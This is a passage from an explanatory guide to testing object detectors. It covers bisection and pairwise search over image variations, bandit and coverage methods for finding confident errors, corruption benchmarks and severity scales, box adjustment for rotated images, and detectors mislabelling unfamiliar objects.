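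Like the zero-failure bound, Good–Turing needs random samples from a fixed source. Software testing shows what can happen when tests are adaptive instead. Programs called greybox fuzzers make random changes to inputs and keep the ones that reach new code, so earlier results steer later tests. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators put the remaining risk far too low for such programs, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as earlier results direct the search. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop testing when a test many times longer was needed to reach the intended level of risk. A tester who follows suggestions from image to image could be misled in the same way.

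### Finding a threshold by halving

Image variations allow a more exact search. If the detector finds a car in a photograph at full brightness and misses it when the picture is black, Eva can test 50 per cent brightness next. If the detector still finds the car, the switch from success to failure lies between 0 and 50 per cent. If not, it lies between 50 and 100. Each further run of this method, called bisection, halves the interval, so seven runs narrow it to 1/128 of its original width, less than 1 per cent. Going down in steps of 1 per cent could take a hundred runs.

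If the true threshold is 37 per cent, the seven runs are at 50, 25, 37.5, 31.3, 34.4, 35.9 and 36.7 per cent. The detector finds the car at 50 and 37.5 and misses it at the other five, so the threshold must lie between 36.7 and 37.5.

This conclusion assumes that the result switches only once. Suppose the detector also misses the car between 60 and 70 per cent brightness, perhaps because a shadow there blends with the bonnet. The seven runs would be the same, because bisection never returns to the upper half after a success at 50, and Eva would conclude that every brightness above 37.5 per cent is safe. If the extra gap lay between 45 and 55 instead, the run at 50 would fail, the search would move upwards, and she would find a threshold near 55 without learning that the detector also works between 37 and 45.

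When the detector gives different results at the two ends of the range, bisection always finds a point where the result changes, but it doesn't show whether there are others. When the results at the two ends match, bisection can't start. For example, rotating a photograph by 360 degrees reproduces the original, so the results at 0 and 360 degrees must match even if the detector fails on every tilted version in between.

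A coarse check first reduces the risk. Eleven runs, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, will hit any gap wider than a tenth of the range. Four more runs at each switch then locate it to within 1 per cent, for a total of 15 runs with one switch and 23 with three. The check can still miss a narrow gap.

A precise threshold for one photograph may not be very useful anyway. The 37 per cent threshold applies to one car in one street, and the detector might stop detecting another car at 20 or 60 per cent. If thresholds vary that much, seven runs on one photograph are less useful than two or three runs on each of several. Benchmarks typically use many photographs and only a few severity levels.

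### Combinations of variations

A learner's photograph may be dark, blurred and tilted at once. With ten levels each of brightness, blur and rotation, every photograph has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 versions. Changing one property at a time requires only 28 versions, counting the unaltered image once, but it can't show whether a detector that handles darkness and blur separately fails when an image is both dark and blurred.

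Testers often compromise by covering every pair of settings. Each brightness level then appears with each blur level in at least one image, and the same holds for brightness and rotation and for blur and rotation. For three variations at ten levels each, 100 images are enough. If the levels are numbered 0 to 9, the tester can use each combination of brightness and rotation once and set the blur level to the last digit of their sum. Ten variations at ten levels have ten billion combinations, but 121 well-chosen images can cover every pair.

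Pairwise testing will find any failure that depends on only two settings. A failure that needs one exact combination of three settings has only a one-in-ten chance of being among the 100 images. But failures usually don't depend on one exact level. If the detector fails whenever all three properties are at level 7 or above, 27 of the 1,000 combinations will fail, and the 100 images chosen by the last-digit rule include three of them.

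The properties can include more than digital effects. In *AI Test Modeling for Computer Vision System*, Gao and Agarwal list combinations of distance, blur, brightness and greyscale in decision tables to test Seek, an app that identifies plants and animals. Combinations of categories and scenes multiply in the same way, but categories and scenes have no natural levels by which a tester could know when the list is complete.

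### Searching a collection for confident errors

When a tester has a large collection of unlabelled images, a program can choose which ones a person should check. Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for this in the same paper as their definition of an unknown unknown, given earlier. Their program needs only a classifier's labels and confidence scores, not its code or training data. The tester picks one label for which mistakes would be serious, and the program searches the items given that label with a confidence above 0.65.

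It first divides these items into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. Then it treats the choice of group as a "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. The program checks one item from every group and afterwards chooses the group *i* with the highest value of

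$$\bar{u}(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}(i)$ is the group's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of its items that a person has checked, and *N* is the total number checked. For images, Lakkaraju and colleagues set the reward at 0.8 for a confident error and −0.2 for anything else, because every check costs time. They also give old results less weight as a group runs out of items, which the following example ignores.

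Suppose a person has checked ten white dogs and found four errors, and checked two brown dogs and found none. The white dogs have an average reward of 0.2 and a total of 0.90, while the brown dogs have −0.2 and a total of 1.38. The program picks a brown dog next, because two checks are too few to rule the group out. If three more brown dogs have correct labels, the totals become 0.94 for white and 0.84 for brown, and the program returns to the white dogs.

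Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three collections of text and one of cat and dog photographs, allowing it to check a fifth of the items. On the photographs, it did better than choosing items at random, choosing the least confident items, and two methods that had access to the training data. The errors were also concentrated in particular groups, as the method requires. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors were spread over the groups, was about a third lower than when the researchers shuffled items between groups at random.

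Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected to the reward. It is the same for a new sort of error as for a near-copy of the last one, so the program has every reason to stay where it is already finding errors. In their own experiment with cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were tabbies near a cage. They proposed to score a set *S* of discovered errors by how well it covers the whole collection:

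$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \text{sim}(x,q)$$

Each item *x* in the collection contributes to the score its similarity to the nearest discovered error *q*, multiplied by the classifier's confidence $c_x$. A second error on a tabby near a cage adds almost nothing because the first already covers the same neighbours, while an error in a different part of the collection adds a lot. At each step the program picks the item with the largest expected gain, which is the estimated chance that the item is an error multiplied by the gain if it is.

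By this score, the coverage method beat the bandit by 24 to 46 per cent on the four collections, though the bandit was designed for a different goal. The coverage method averaged 60.9 per cent of the score of a similar program that knew all the errors in advance, but only 48 per cent on the photographs. It has no worst-case guarantee, since the model could be right about every item the method picks. It also assumes that an error on one item is informative about similar items, so it needs a sensible measure of similarity. For the photographs, Bansal and Weld compared raw pixel values, which can change greatly when the same cat shifts slightly in the frame.

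Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, criticised both methods for counting errors that the confidence scores already predict. If the scores are accurate, the classifier will be wrong on 35 per cent of items with a confidence of 0.65, and finding those errors reveals nothing new about it. Maurer and Bennette suggested dividing the number of errors found by the number the scores predict. For 20 items with a confidence of 0.8, the scores predict four errors, so finding eight would give a ratio of 2 and suggest overconfidence.

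Maurer and Bennette also found that checking the least confident items gave a higher coverage score than the coverage method on all four collections. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Part of the difference may be that Maurer and Bennette repeated the search on a thousand random samples of 1,000 items each. They think the simple method succeeds because the coverage score rewards errors *near* confident predictions, even when the errors themselves have low confidence.

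A more basic objection is that errors need not cluster as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume. For three of the four collections, the researchers had removed particular groups from the training data, such as every dog that wasn't black, so there were clusters to find. Errors with other causes may be scattered. The program also can't use a cluster unless the available features can describe it. If it had only the colours in each image, for example, it couldn't pick out a group of fallen bicycles. A tester can check whether the search is working by setting aside part of the budget for random images. If the guided search finds errors no faster than random choice, there is little reason to continue it.

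Both methods would need changes before a tester could use them on an object detector. They search only among confident labels in an existing collection, so neither would send a missed object to a person for checking. They also can't propose an image from outside the collection, unlike the human testers in Beat the Machine and AdaVision, discussed below.

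## Experiments with brightness, blur and rotation

A tester can make many test images from one labelled photograph by darkening, blurring or rotating it, which is quicker than finding new photographs. Researchers have tested detectors this way on a large scale since 2019. Their results can help someone who has only one photograph, but the strength of each change matters, as does whether the original boxes still fit the altered image.

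### How a program makes each variation

*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) uses a common method to change brightness. The program converts the image to a format that stores brightness separately from colour, multiplies every pixel's brightness by the same factor, and caps the results at 255. Doubling the brightness therefore turns values of 150 and 200 both into 255, which removes any edge between them. Strong darkening also loses detail, because at 10 per cent brightness the 256 possible values shrink to about 26. Objects don't move when the brightness changes, so the original bounding boxes still fit.

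The usual blur is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets the strength. With $\sigma = 1$, a direct neighbour counts 61 per cent as much as the central pixel, and a pixel two places away counts 14 per cent as much. The boxes stay in place here as well, although the edges of the objects become harder to locate.

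The effect of a blur also depends on whether the tester applies it before or after the photograph is shrunk. Detectors usually shrink a photograph before they process it, often to a width of 640 pixels. Blurring a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide with $\sigma = 5$ and then shrinking it to 640 leaves a blur of 0.8 pixels, whereas blurring it after shrinking leaves the full five. The shrinking method can matter too. When Niżeniec and colleagues added strong noise to photographs of workshop tools, YOLOv8 had an mAP of 29 per cent with the standard resizing method and 78 per cent with one that averages over small areas, which smooths out noise. It is therefore safest to alter the photograph at full size and let the app's own code shrink it.

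Rotation causes more trouble because a tilted photograph no longer fits its original frame, so the program has to cut off the corners or shrink the picture. Niżeniec and colleagues shrink it and blend it into a background. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, turned by 30 degrees, has to shrink to 65 per cent of its original width and height to fit. Small objects are harder to detect, so a detector that misses a car may have failed because the car is smaller, not because it is tilted. A tester can check this by running the detector on the upright photograph, shrunk by the same amount.

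### What people can still see

If a tester darkens a street image until nobody could see the car, a detector that returns nothing has made no mistake. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal requirement that a change to an image shouldn't affect the model's answer if it doesn't affect what people recognise.

To apply the requirement, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the eye. The settings of the program won't do, because brightening a dark photograph can make objects clearer while brightening a pale one hides them. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

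$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A VIF above 1 means that the change improved the picture, and the formula counts that as no damage.

About 2,000 people took part in an experiment on recognising cars under eight kinds of change, including brightness and the blur of a badly focused lens. Their answers set the limits for each change. Under artificial frost, a model's accuracy should not fall while $\Delta_v$, the measured loss of visual information, is at most 0.84. A separate requirement, that the model should keep giving the same labels as before, applies up to 0.91. The limits are high because people can still recognise a car after most of the measured information is lost. In one photograph, a brightness change scored 0.507 and a defocus blur 0.985. The classifier ResNet50 recognised the car after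 the brightness change but not after the blur, though Hu and colleagues report that people easily recognise it in both versions.

They write that the requirement also suits object detectors, with average precision as the accuracy metric, but they tested it only on classifiers. Recognising that a picture contains a car is easier than finding every object in it. A blur that leaves a nearby car obvious may erase a pedestrian 20 pixels tall, so a limit that people set by looking at cars could be far too generous for a street scene. The measure also doesn't cover rotation, because it suits changes that leave everything where it was, such as noise, blur, brightness, contrast and colour.

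A simpler check for a single photograph is to have a colleague who hasn't seen the original draw boxes on the altered version. Eva is a poor judge because she already knows where the car is.

### The first corruption benchmark for detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, brought this kind of test to detectors. They took 15 "corruptions" that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for classifiers, among them brightness, four kinds of blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, and adapted them to images of any size. Rotation was not on the list. Each corruption has five severity levels. The researchers applied every corruption at every level to the test images of three collections and kept the original boxes. They then averaged the detector's accuracy *P* over all 75 combinations of corruption *c* and level *s*:

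$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

The abbreviation stands for "mean performance under corruption". A standard detector of the time, Faster R-CNN, lost between two-fifths and two-thirds of its accuracy.

| Collection | Original images | Altered images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
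| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The PASCAL scores are higher partly because they require an IoU of only 0.5, while the others average over stricter thresholds.

Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. Some of the performance loss there may be unavoidable, because strong blur or heavy snow can wipe out a distant pedestrian who is still labeled in the benchmark and therefore counts as a miss. Nobody checked which objects a person could still find, so the figures probably overstate how often the detector missed a visible object.

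The best detector Michaelis and colleagues tested kept 65 per cent of its accuracy on COCO when the images were altered. Among versions of Faster R-CNN, a more powerful image-processing network raised the scores on clean and altered images by about the same number of points, except for blur. Versions with more elaborate components for drawing and labelling the boxes still kept about 50 per cent of their accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that these later components can't recover information the image-processing network has lost.

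### Blur, brightness and the training images

An average over 75 combinations doesn't show which change hurt performance. Niżeniec and colleagues tested five generations of YOLO detectors, from version 5 to version 11, on separate sets of altered images. On COCO photographs, the detectors coped best with mild blur and changes in brightness, and worst with strong blur and noise. The researchers made large changes in brightness, darkening images to between 10 and 50 per cent of their original brightness and brightening them to between two and four times the original.

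*COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) reports results for a related task, in which four models find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects and mark their pixels instead of drawing a box. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the marked and true regions, divided by the sum of the two areas, so it runs from 0 to 1. Each score for altered images is an average over five levels of alteration. Brightness fell in steps from 85 to 30 per cent, and the radius of the Gaussian blur rose from 0.8 to 2.5 pixels.

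| Model | Original images | Darker | Gaussian blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.580 | 0.549 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.660 | 0.508 | 0.523 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.649 | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.614 |

Darkening barely lowered SINet-v2's score, while blur lowered it by a fifth or more. At the strongest level of motion blur, its score fell to 0.439. RobustCODLite scored higher, at 0.562, but Sayem had trained it on images with the same eight kinds of alteration.

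Sayem attributes the difference to how each change affects edges and texture. Darkening scales neighbouring pixels similarly, so outlines remain, while blur removes the fine detail that separates an object from its background. Detecting camouflaged objects depends on this detail more than detecting most other objects does, so the difference should be smaller for a red car on a grey road. Texture also seems to matter for ordinary detectors. When Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images with the textures of random paintings, Faster R-CNN's average score on altered COCO images rose from 18.2 to 20.4, but its score on unaltered images fell from 36.3 to 34.6.

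The order can reverse with other training images. Niżeniec and colleagues also trained the YOLO models on their own photographs of 23 kinds of workshop tools, all taken from above in even light. These detectors handled blur and rotation well, but struggled with changes in brightness and with strong noise. The training set included altered copies, but their brightness ranged only from 75 to 120 per cent of the original, a much narrower range than in the tests. COCO photographs were taken in many kinds of light, which probably explains why detectors trained on them cope better with changes in brightness. A tool that always suggests darkening the image would therefore be more useful for testing a detector trained on the workshop photographs than one trained on COCO.

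A detector that copes with darkened images may still fail at night. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime driving scenes and tested it on real day and night scenes. Its accuracy fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night, a loss of more than a quarter. Multiplying every pixel by 0.3 darkens an image but doesn't add the headlights, deep shadows and grainy patches of a real night scene.

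Real blur is also less uniform than digitally added blur. A cyclist may be blurred while the street behind is sharp. In *Benchmarking performance of object detection under image distortions in an uncontrolled environment*, Beghdadi, Mallem and Beji (2022) therefore added versions of COCO images with motion blur, poor focus or backlighting in only part of the picture.

### Why "level 3" has no fixed meaning

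The largest recent set of such tests is COCO-Degradation, which Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) present in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They collected 59 alterations from earlier work and applied each at five levels to the 5,000 COCO validation images, producing almost 1.5 million test images. Their main detector was YOLOv10, and they repeated the tests with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR.

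The alterations come from the corruption benchmarks, research on how people judge image quality, and simulated camera faults such as a damaged focus motor. At the same nominal level, alterations from the corruption benchmarks generally reduce YOLOv10's accuracy more than those from image-quality research. This is largely because the benchmark designers chose levels to stress a model, while image-quality researchers aim for steps that look about equally large to a person.

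Becker and colleagues compared the scales by measuring how far each altered image was from its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, because these match human judgements of similarity better than raw pixel differences do. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and rises as they become less similar.

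Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 gave these averages on COCO images. One follows ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark for classifiers, and the other comes from ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality.

| Level | ImageNet-C: PSNR | ImageNet-C: LPIPS | ARNIQA: PSNR | ARNIQA: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 0.17 | 50.0 dB | 0.00 |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 0.32 | 35.6 dB | 0.03 |
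| 3 | 22.9 dB | 0.40 | 27.4 dB | 0.16 |
| 4 | 21.9 dB | 0.46 | 24.2 dB | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 0.54 | 21.3 dB | 0.49 |

At level 3, the typical pixel difference is about 18 brightness steps out of 255 with the ImageNet-C blur and 11 with the ARNIQA blur. By both measures, level 3 of the ARNIQA blur is close to level 1 of the ImageNet-C blur, and level 1 of the ARNIQA blur leaves the image practically unchanged. The same detector could therefore pass level 3 with the ARNIQA blur and fail it with the ImageNet-C blur.

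*REALIS* (2026), a collection for testing programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, has another five-level Gaussian blur. Its strongest level has a PSNR of 24.5 dB, about the same as level 2 of the ImageNet-C blur, although the two figures come from different images.

A third measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares patterns of light and dark in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. It ranks the two blurs the other way, with the ImageNet-C blur at level 3 milder at 0.985 against 0.919. However, the two sets of SSIM values are hard to reconcile. At level 5, the blurs are close in PSNR and LPIPS, yet their SSIM values are 0.968 and 0.607. *REALIS* reports an SSIM of 0.77 for its blur at 24.5 dB, much closer to the ARNIQA blur (0.80 at 24.2 dB) than to the ImageNet-C blur (0.99 at 24.3 dB). Perhaps Becker and colleagues calculated SSIM with different settings for the ImageNet-C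 images.

Some of their other measurements look doubtful. For the mildest JPEG compression in the ARNIQA set, they give a PSNR of 4.9 dB, which would mean a typical difference of about 145 steps per pixel. Ordinary JPEG compression changes an image far less, and the mildest version in the ImageNet-C set has a PSNR of 28.1 dB. The figures for Gaussian blur are plausible, but the rest of the table needs checking before anyone uses it to match levels.

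Severity levels can also be out of order within one scale. In the ImageNet-C set, "elastic transform", which pushes parts of the image sideways, has a PSNR of 12.8 dB at level 2 and 18.2 dB at level 5, so the nominally more severe version changes the pixels less. Becker and colleagues add that the benchmark doesn't move the boxes when the objects move, so part of the measured performance loss comes from wrong boxes.

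PSNR is a reasonable way to match one blur with another, but it can't predict whether blur or brightness will do more harm. At level 3 in the ImageNet-C set, the brightness change has a PSNR of 12.9 dB and the blur 22.9 dB, which means the brightness change alters pixels much more. When Michaelis and colleagues compared corruption types, the ones that changed pixels most tended to do slightly less harm (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and the share of accuracy kept). Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave local patterns intact, while one kind of noise does serious damage even though it alters only a few pixels.

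A tester should therefore record the program and its settings, such as "Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 3$, on the full-size image", rather than a level. The five levels also may not reach the competence boundary. Becker and colleagues observed that a detector can remain fairly stable up to the strongest level and then get much worse just beyond it. For a single photograph, the bisection method described earlier finds the switch more directly because it adjusts the setting itself.

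### Boxes on a rotated image

When a program rotates an image, the box has to change as well. Detectors and testers use upright boxes, so the program can't simply tilt the old one. The usual solution is to tilt the old box with the image and draw a new upright box around it. If the old box has width *w* and height *h* and turns by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, the new width is

$$w\cos\theta + h\sin\theta$$

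This box is certain to contain the object, but it is often too big, because few objects reach into the corners of their box. If the object is an ellipse, its true width after the turn is only

$$\sqrt{w^2\cos^2\theta + h^2\sin^2\theta}$$

For the heights, *w* and *h* swap places in both formulas.

Suppose an elliptical object, such as a rugby ball, has a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high. After the image is rotated by 30 degrees, the ball spans about 89 by 61 pixels, but a new box drawn around the tilted original box measures about 107 by 85. If the detector returns the correct 89 by 61 box, its IoU with the oversized one is 0.60. The IoU depends on the object's shape, which the original box doesn't record.

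| Object in the 100 × 40 box | True box after 30° | IoU of a perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that fills the box | 107 × 85 | 1.00 |
| A ball touching each side once | 89 × 61 | 0.60 |
| A thin pole along the diagonal | 107 × 15 | 0.18 |

The turn brings the pole closer to horizontal. A perfect box on the ball would count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it would pass only two of COCO's ten thresholds. An IoU of 0.60 is also low enough for a warning in fAIlureNotes. A perfect box on the pole would count as a false detection, and the pole would count as missed. Turns of 90, 180 or 270 degrees avoid the problem because the rotated box is upright again.

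Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, looked for a better rule. They generated random shapes that touched each side of a box, rotated them, and searched for the shape whose new box agreed best, on average, with the true boxes of all the others. The search produced an ellipse, so a program can treat every object as an ellipse and use the shorter formula. The ellipse is the best single guess, but it is often a poor one. Its average IoU with the true boxes was only about 0.73, and for the pole it would be 0.24.

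Kalra and colleagues focused mainly on training, where oversized boxes do lasting harm. They trained the RetinaNet detector on tilted COCO images with different rules for the boxes, and tested it on images at several angles. For the test, they took the true boxes from hand-drawn outlines of the objects, so the labelling problem doesn't affect the scores.

| Boxes used in training | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
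|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the tilted box | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Around an ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Ellipse, with allowance for uncertain boxes | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

At 30 degrees, the detector lost almost half its average precision with the usual rule and 17 per cent with the best version. The second figure is a fairer estimate of how tilt itself affects a detector trained on tilted images. The usual rule was nevertheless standard in popular software when Kalra and colleagues wrote. They mention that the makers of fastai, a software library, advised rotating training images by no more than three degrees.

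A tester with only a few images can ignore these rules and redraw each box by hand in a few seconds. For thousands of images, the tester can compute exact boxes from hand-drawn outlines like COCO's. If the images have no outlines, only quarter turns are sure to keep the boxes exact.

### Whether tilted photographs are a fair test

Niżeniec and colleagues rotated their tool photographs by 15 to 345 degrees but left rotation out of their COCO tests. They argue that rotation isn't typical of the disturbances in COCO photographs, and that rotating and shrinking the images could lower their quality and distort the results. Leaving rotation out makes sense for comparing detectors on COCO, where most pictures are upright, and so does keeping it for the tools, since a hammer on a workbench can point in any direction.

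Eva's learners, however, will photograph streets and kitchens with a phone in one hand, and some of their pictures will be crooked. Phones also record their orientation, and an app that ignores this may pass the detector a sideways photograph. Small tilts and quarter turns are therefore realistic for her app, but a turn of 140 degrees is not. The quality objection is also weaker for her, because she can shrink the upright photograph by the same amount and compare the results.

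Rotating the image is a poor substitute for some real cases. When a bicycle falls over, the street stays level. When Eva rotates the whole photograph, the street turns too, and the detector may be reacting to the tilted houses. Rotating a photograph also doesn't show the other side of an object. That takes a new picture or a three-dimensional model, as a later section describes.

Hu and colleagues tried to decide which image variations are realistic with a checklist. They started with a published list of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that could apply to a single image, such as an out-of-focus lens. A variation counted as realistic if it could produce one of these hazards. Of 50 variations in two popular software packages, 45 qualified. The checklist helps testers find variations they have forgotten, but it excludes too few to show which ones matter for a particular app,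 since that depends on who takes the pictures and how.

### Using averages to test one photograph

mAP depends on loose boxes and false alarms as well as missed objects, so Faster R-CNN didn't necessarily miss half of the objects it had found before when its score on COCO halved. A fall in mAP also doesn't measure the chance that a detector will fail on a given image, because a moderate average loss could come from a small loss on every photograph or a complete failure on some.

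In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to several detectors. The monitor uses a detector's internal features to estimate how far an image is from a typical clean one. The researchers tested 24 alterations at five levels each, and compared how well the monitor could tell altered images from clean ones with how much mAP YOLOv10 lost. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the amounts agreed much less, with an ordinary correlation of 0.41. Becker and colleagues caution that a detector can succeed on a badly degraded image and fail on a clean one, so even a good monitor can't show whether a particular result is right.

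The detector's own confidence gives even less warning. In the same study, the researchers measured how often a score ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would be right half the time. The confidence of one version of the detector RetinaNet was right in 53 per cent of cases at level 1 and 78 per cent at level 5, compared with 89 and 97 per cent for the new monitor on YOLOv10. This tests how well a score spots altered images, not errors, and a detector's confidence need not fall if it handles mild blur well. But under strong alteration its boxes may disappear, along with their confidence scores.

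The averages can help a tester decide where to start. With a detector trained on COCO, Eva should probably try strong blur before darkening. If she has more time, she can repeat the test on several photographs. Suppose she takes 20 in which the detector finds a car, applies the same blur to each, checks that the cars are still visible, and finds that the detector now misses eight. The blur caused those eight misses, because nothing else changed. If her 20 photographs are a random sample of such pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in which the detector would miss the car is 19 to 64 per cent. From one photograph, she could have learned only that the blur can make the detector miss a car, or that it doesn't always do so.

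## Experiments with objects close to the detector's categories

A tester can change the object rather than darken or tilt the photograph, keeping the conditions ordinary and replacing an object in the detector's label set with one from a similar category outside it. Designers need this kind of test because two-thirds of the objects that participants drew in the fAIlureNotes trial were outside DETR's label set. A detector may give such an object a wrong name or return nothing, depending partly on how close the object is to the known categories.

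### Kinds of neighbour

Categories can be close in meaning, like taxi and car or goat and cow. Dictionaries record such relations, and the Guide rule in fAIlureNotes relies on one such dictionary. Categories can also look alike. A laptop and a television both have a flat, bright screen, and a snack packet once set off a school alarm (described in a later section). Other categories are close because they appear in the same places, like croissants and coffee cups.

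Researchers measure how close two categories are in meaning by counting the steps between them in a tree of categories. To measure how alike they look, researchers often use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and compare the numbers it produces for two images. To measure shared surroundings, they can count how often two categories appear in the same photograph. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) did this with 400 kinds of traffic sign in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*. They grouped signs that appear together, trained detectors on the largest group and tested them on the others, to imitate a car driving into a region with unfamiliar signs.

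Many pairs are close in more than one way. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) shows a detector that confidently labels a zebra "horse", and zebras resemble horses in both meaning and looks. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector trained on driving scenes that confidently labels a deer "pedestrian". Deer and pedestrians are far apart in meaning, so the roadside setting or the animal's size or outline may have contributed. A tester could run the detector on images of deer in a meadow. If it still returned "pedestrian", the road would be an unlikely cause.

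### Whether "car" is a wrong answer for a taxi

When DETR labelled Eva's taxi "car", fAIlureNotes recorded a false detection, just as it would have for "truck". But a taxi is a car, and COCO has no more specific label for it.

A category tree allows finer scoring. Suppose "taxi" is a branch of "car", "car" and "truck" are branches of "vehicle", and "vehicle" and "animal" are branches of "object". The distance between two labels is the number of steps between them along the tree.

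| Answer for a taxi | Identical label? | Steps from "taxi" | True of a taxi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No | 1 | Yes |
| Vehicle | No | 2 | Yes |
| Truck | No | 3 | No |
| Object | No | 3 | Yes |
| Cow | No | 5 | No |

By this measure, "car" is the mildest error and "cow" the worst. But "truck" and "object" get the same score, even though "truck" is false and "object" is only vague. It therefore helps to record separately whether an answer is true and how specific it is. How much specificity matters depends on the application. "Car" is good enough for a system that keeps a vehicle at a safe distance from traffic, but not for a learner who wants the German word for "taxi".

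*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tree to decide which answer a detector should give for an object it has never learned. The right answer is the most specific group that contains the object and in which the detector has learned at least two branches. If it has learned dogs and giraffes, the right answer for a zebra is "animal". If it has learned only one kind of kitchen object, "kitchen" isn't available as a group, and the right answer for a fork is "object". There is no partial credit, so "object" is wrong for the zebra. The groups are COCO's 12, and some, such as "kitchen" and "indoor", reflect where things are found more than what they are.

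A tester also has to decide which unfamiliar objects the detector should find. Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to one broad category. An app for identifying animals should then box an unfamiliar animal and label it "unknown", but ignore an unfamiliar chair. They argue that asking for "every unknown object" is unworkable because nobody can say what counts as a separate object. A car's tyres and mirrors, for example, might each count as one.

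Hosoya and colleagues expected this version of the task to be easier, since members of a broad category tend to look alike. They tested three published methods for detecting unknown objects, using animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs that the detectors had not learned. The methods did about as well as a simple baseline that used only an ordinary detector's class scores. Hosoya and colleagues judged none of the three methods good enough for practical use.

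### The elephant labelled "cow"

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) first stated the problem formally in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. Their opening example is a photograph of elephants in which Faster R-CNN detected a "cow" with 0.96 confidence and a "horse" with 0.93. They had trained the detector on PASCAL VOC, whose 20 categories include cows and horses but not elephants.

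Detectors learn to ignore things outside their label set only from the examples in their training images. Faster R-CNN has an extra "background" category for this purpose. Dhamija and colleagues point out that no training set can include examples of every other kind of object, so it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject them all. Faster R-CNN also often scores background above the correct category, even for objects it was trained to detect. The software therefore checks each category's score separately and can return "cow" even when "background" scored higher.

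YOLO detectors of the time used a separate "objectness" score, which their developers intended as the probability that a region contains a known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown objects. Ordinary test scores hide such problems because they count a wrong box on an elephant and a wrong box on a patch of grass as the same kind of error. (The paper calls objects from categories absent in training "unknown unknowns", whatever the detector's confidence.)

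Dhamija and colleagues also proposed a measure, now known as "wilderness impact", of how much precision falls when unfamiliar objects enter the test:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{\text{precision without unfamiliar objects}}{\text{precision with them}} - 1$$

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on familiar material, 80 of them correct, and 20 more on unfamiliar objects. Precision falls from 80/100 to 80/120, and the wilderness impact is 0.8/0.667 − 1, or 0.2. That value equals the number of boxes on unfamiliar objects divided by the number of other boxes.

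Other studies count how many times a detector gives an unfamiliar object a known label, which makes results hard to compare between test sets. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) lists 15,118 of these errors for Faster R-CNN on its smallest mixture of PASCAL and COCO images and 25,472 on its largest. The wilderness impact is almost the same for both, at 18.4 and 18.5 per cent. Hosoya and colleagues add that the counts often include every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, far below the thresholds most users would choose, and that methods change rank when the threshold changes.

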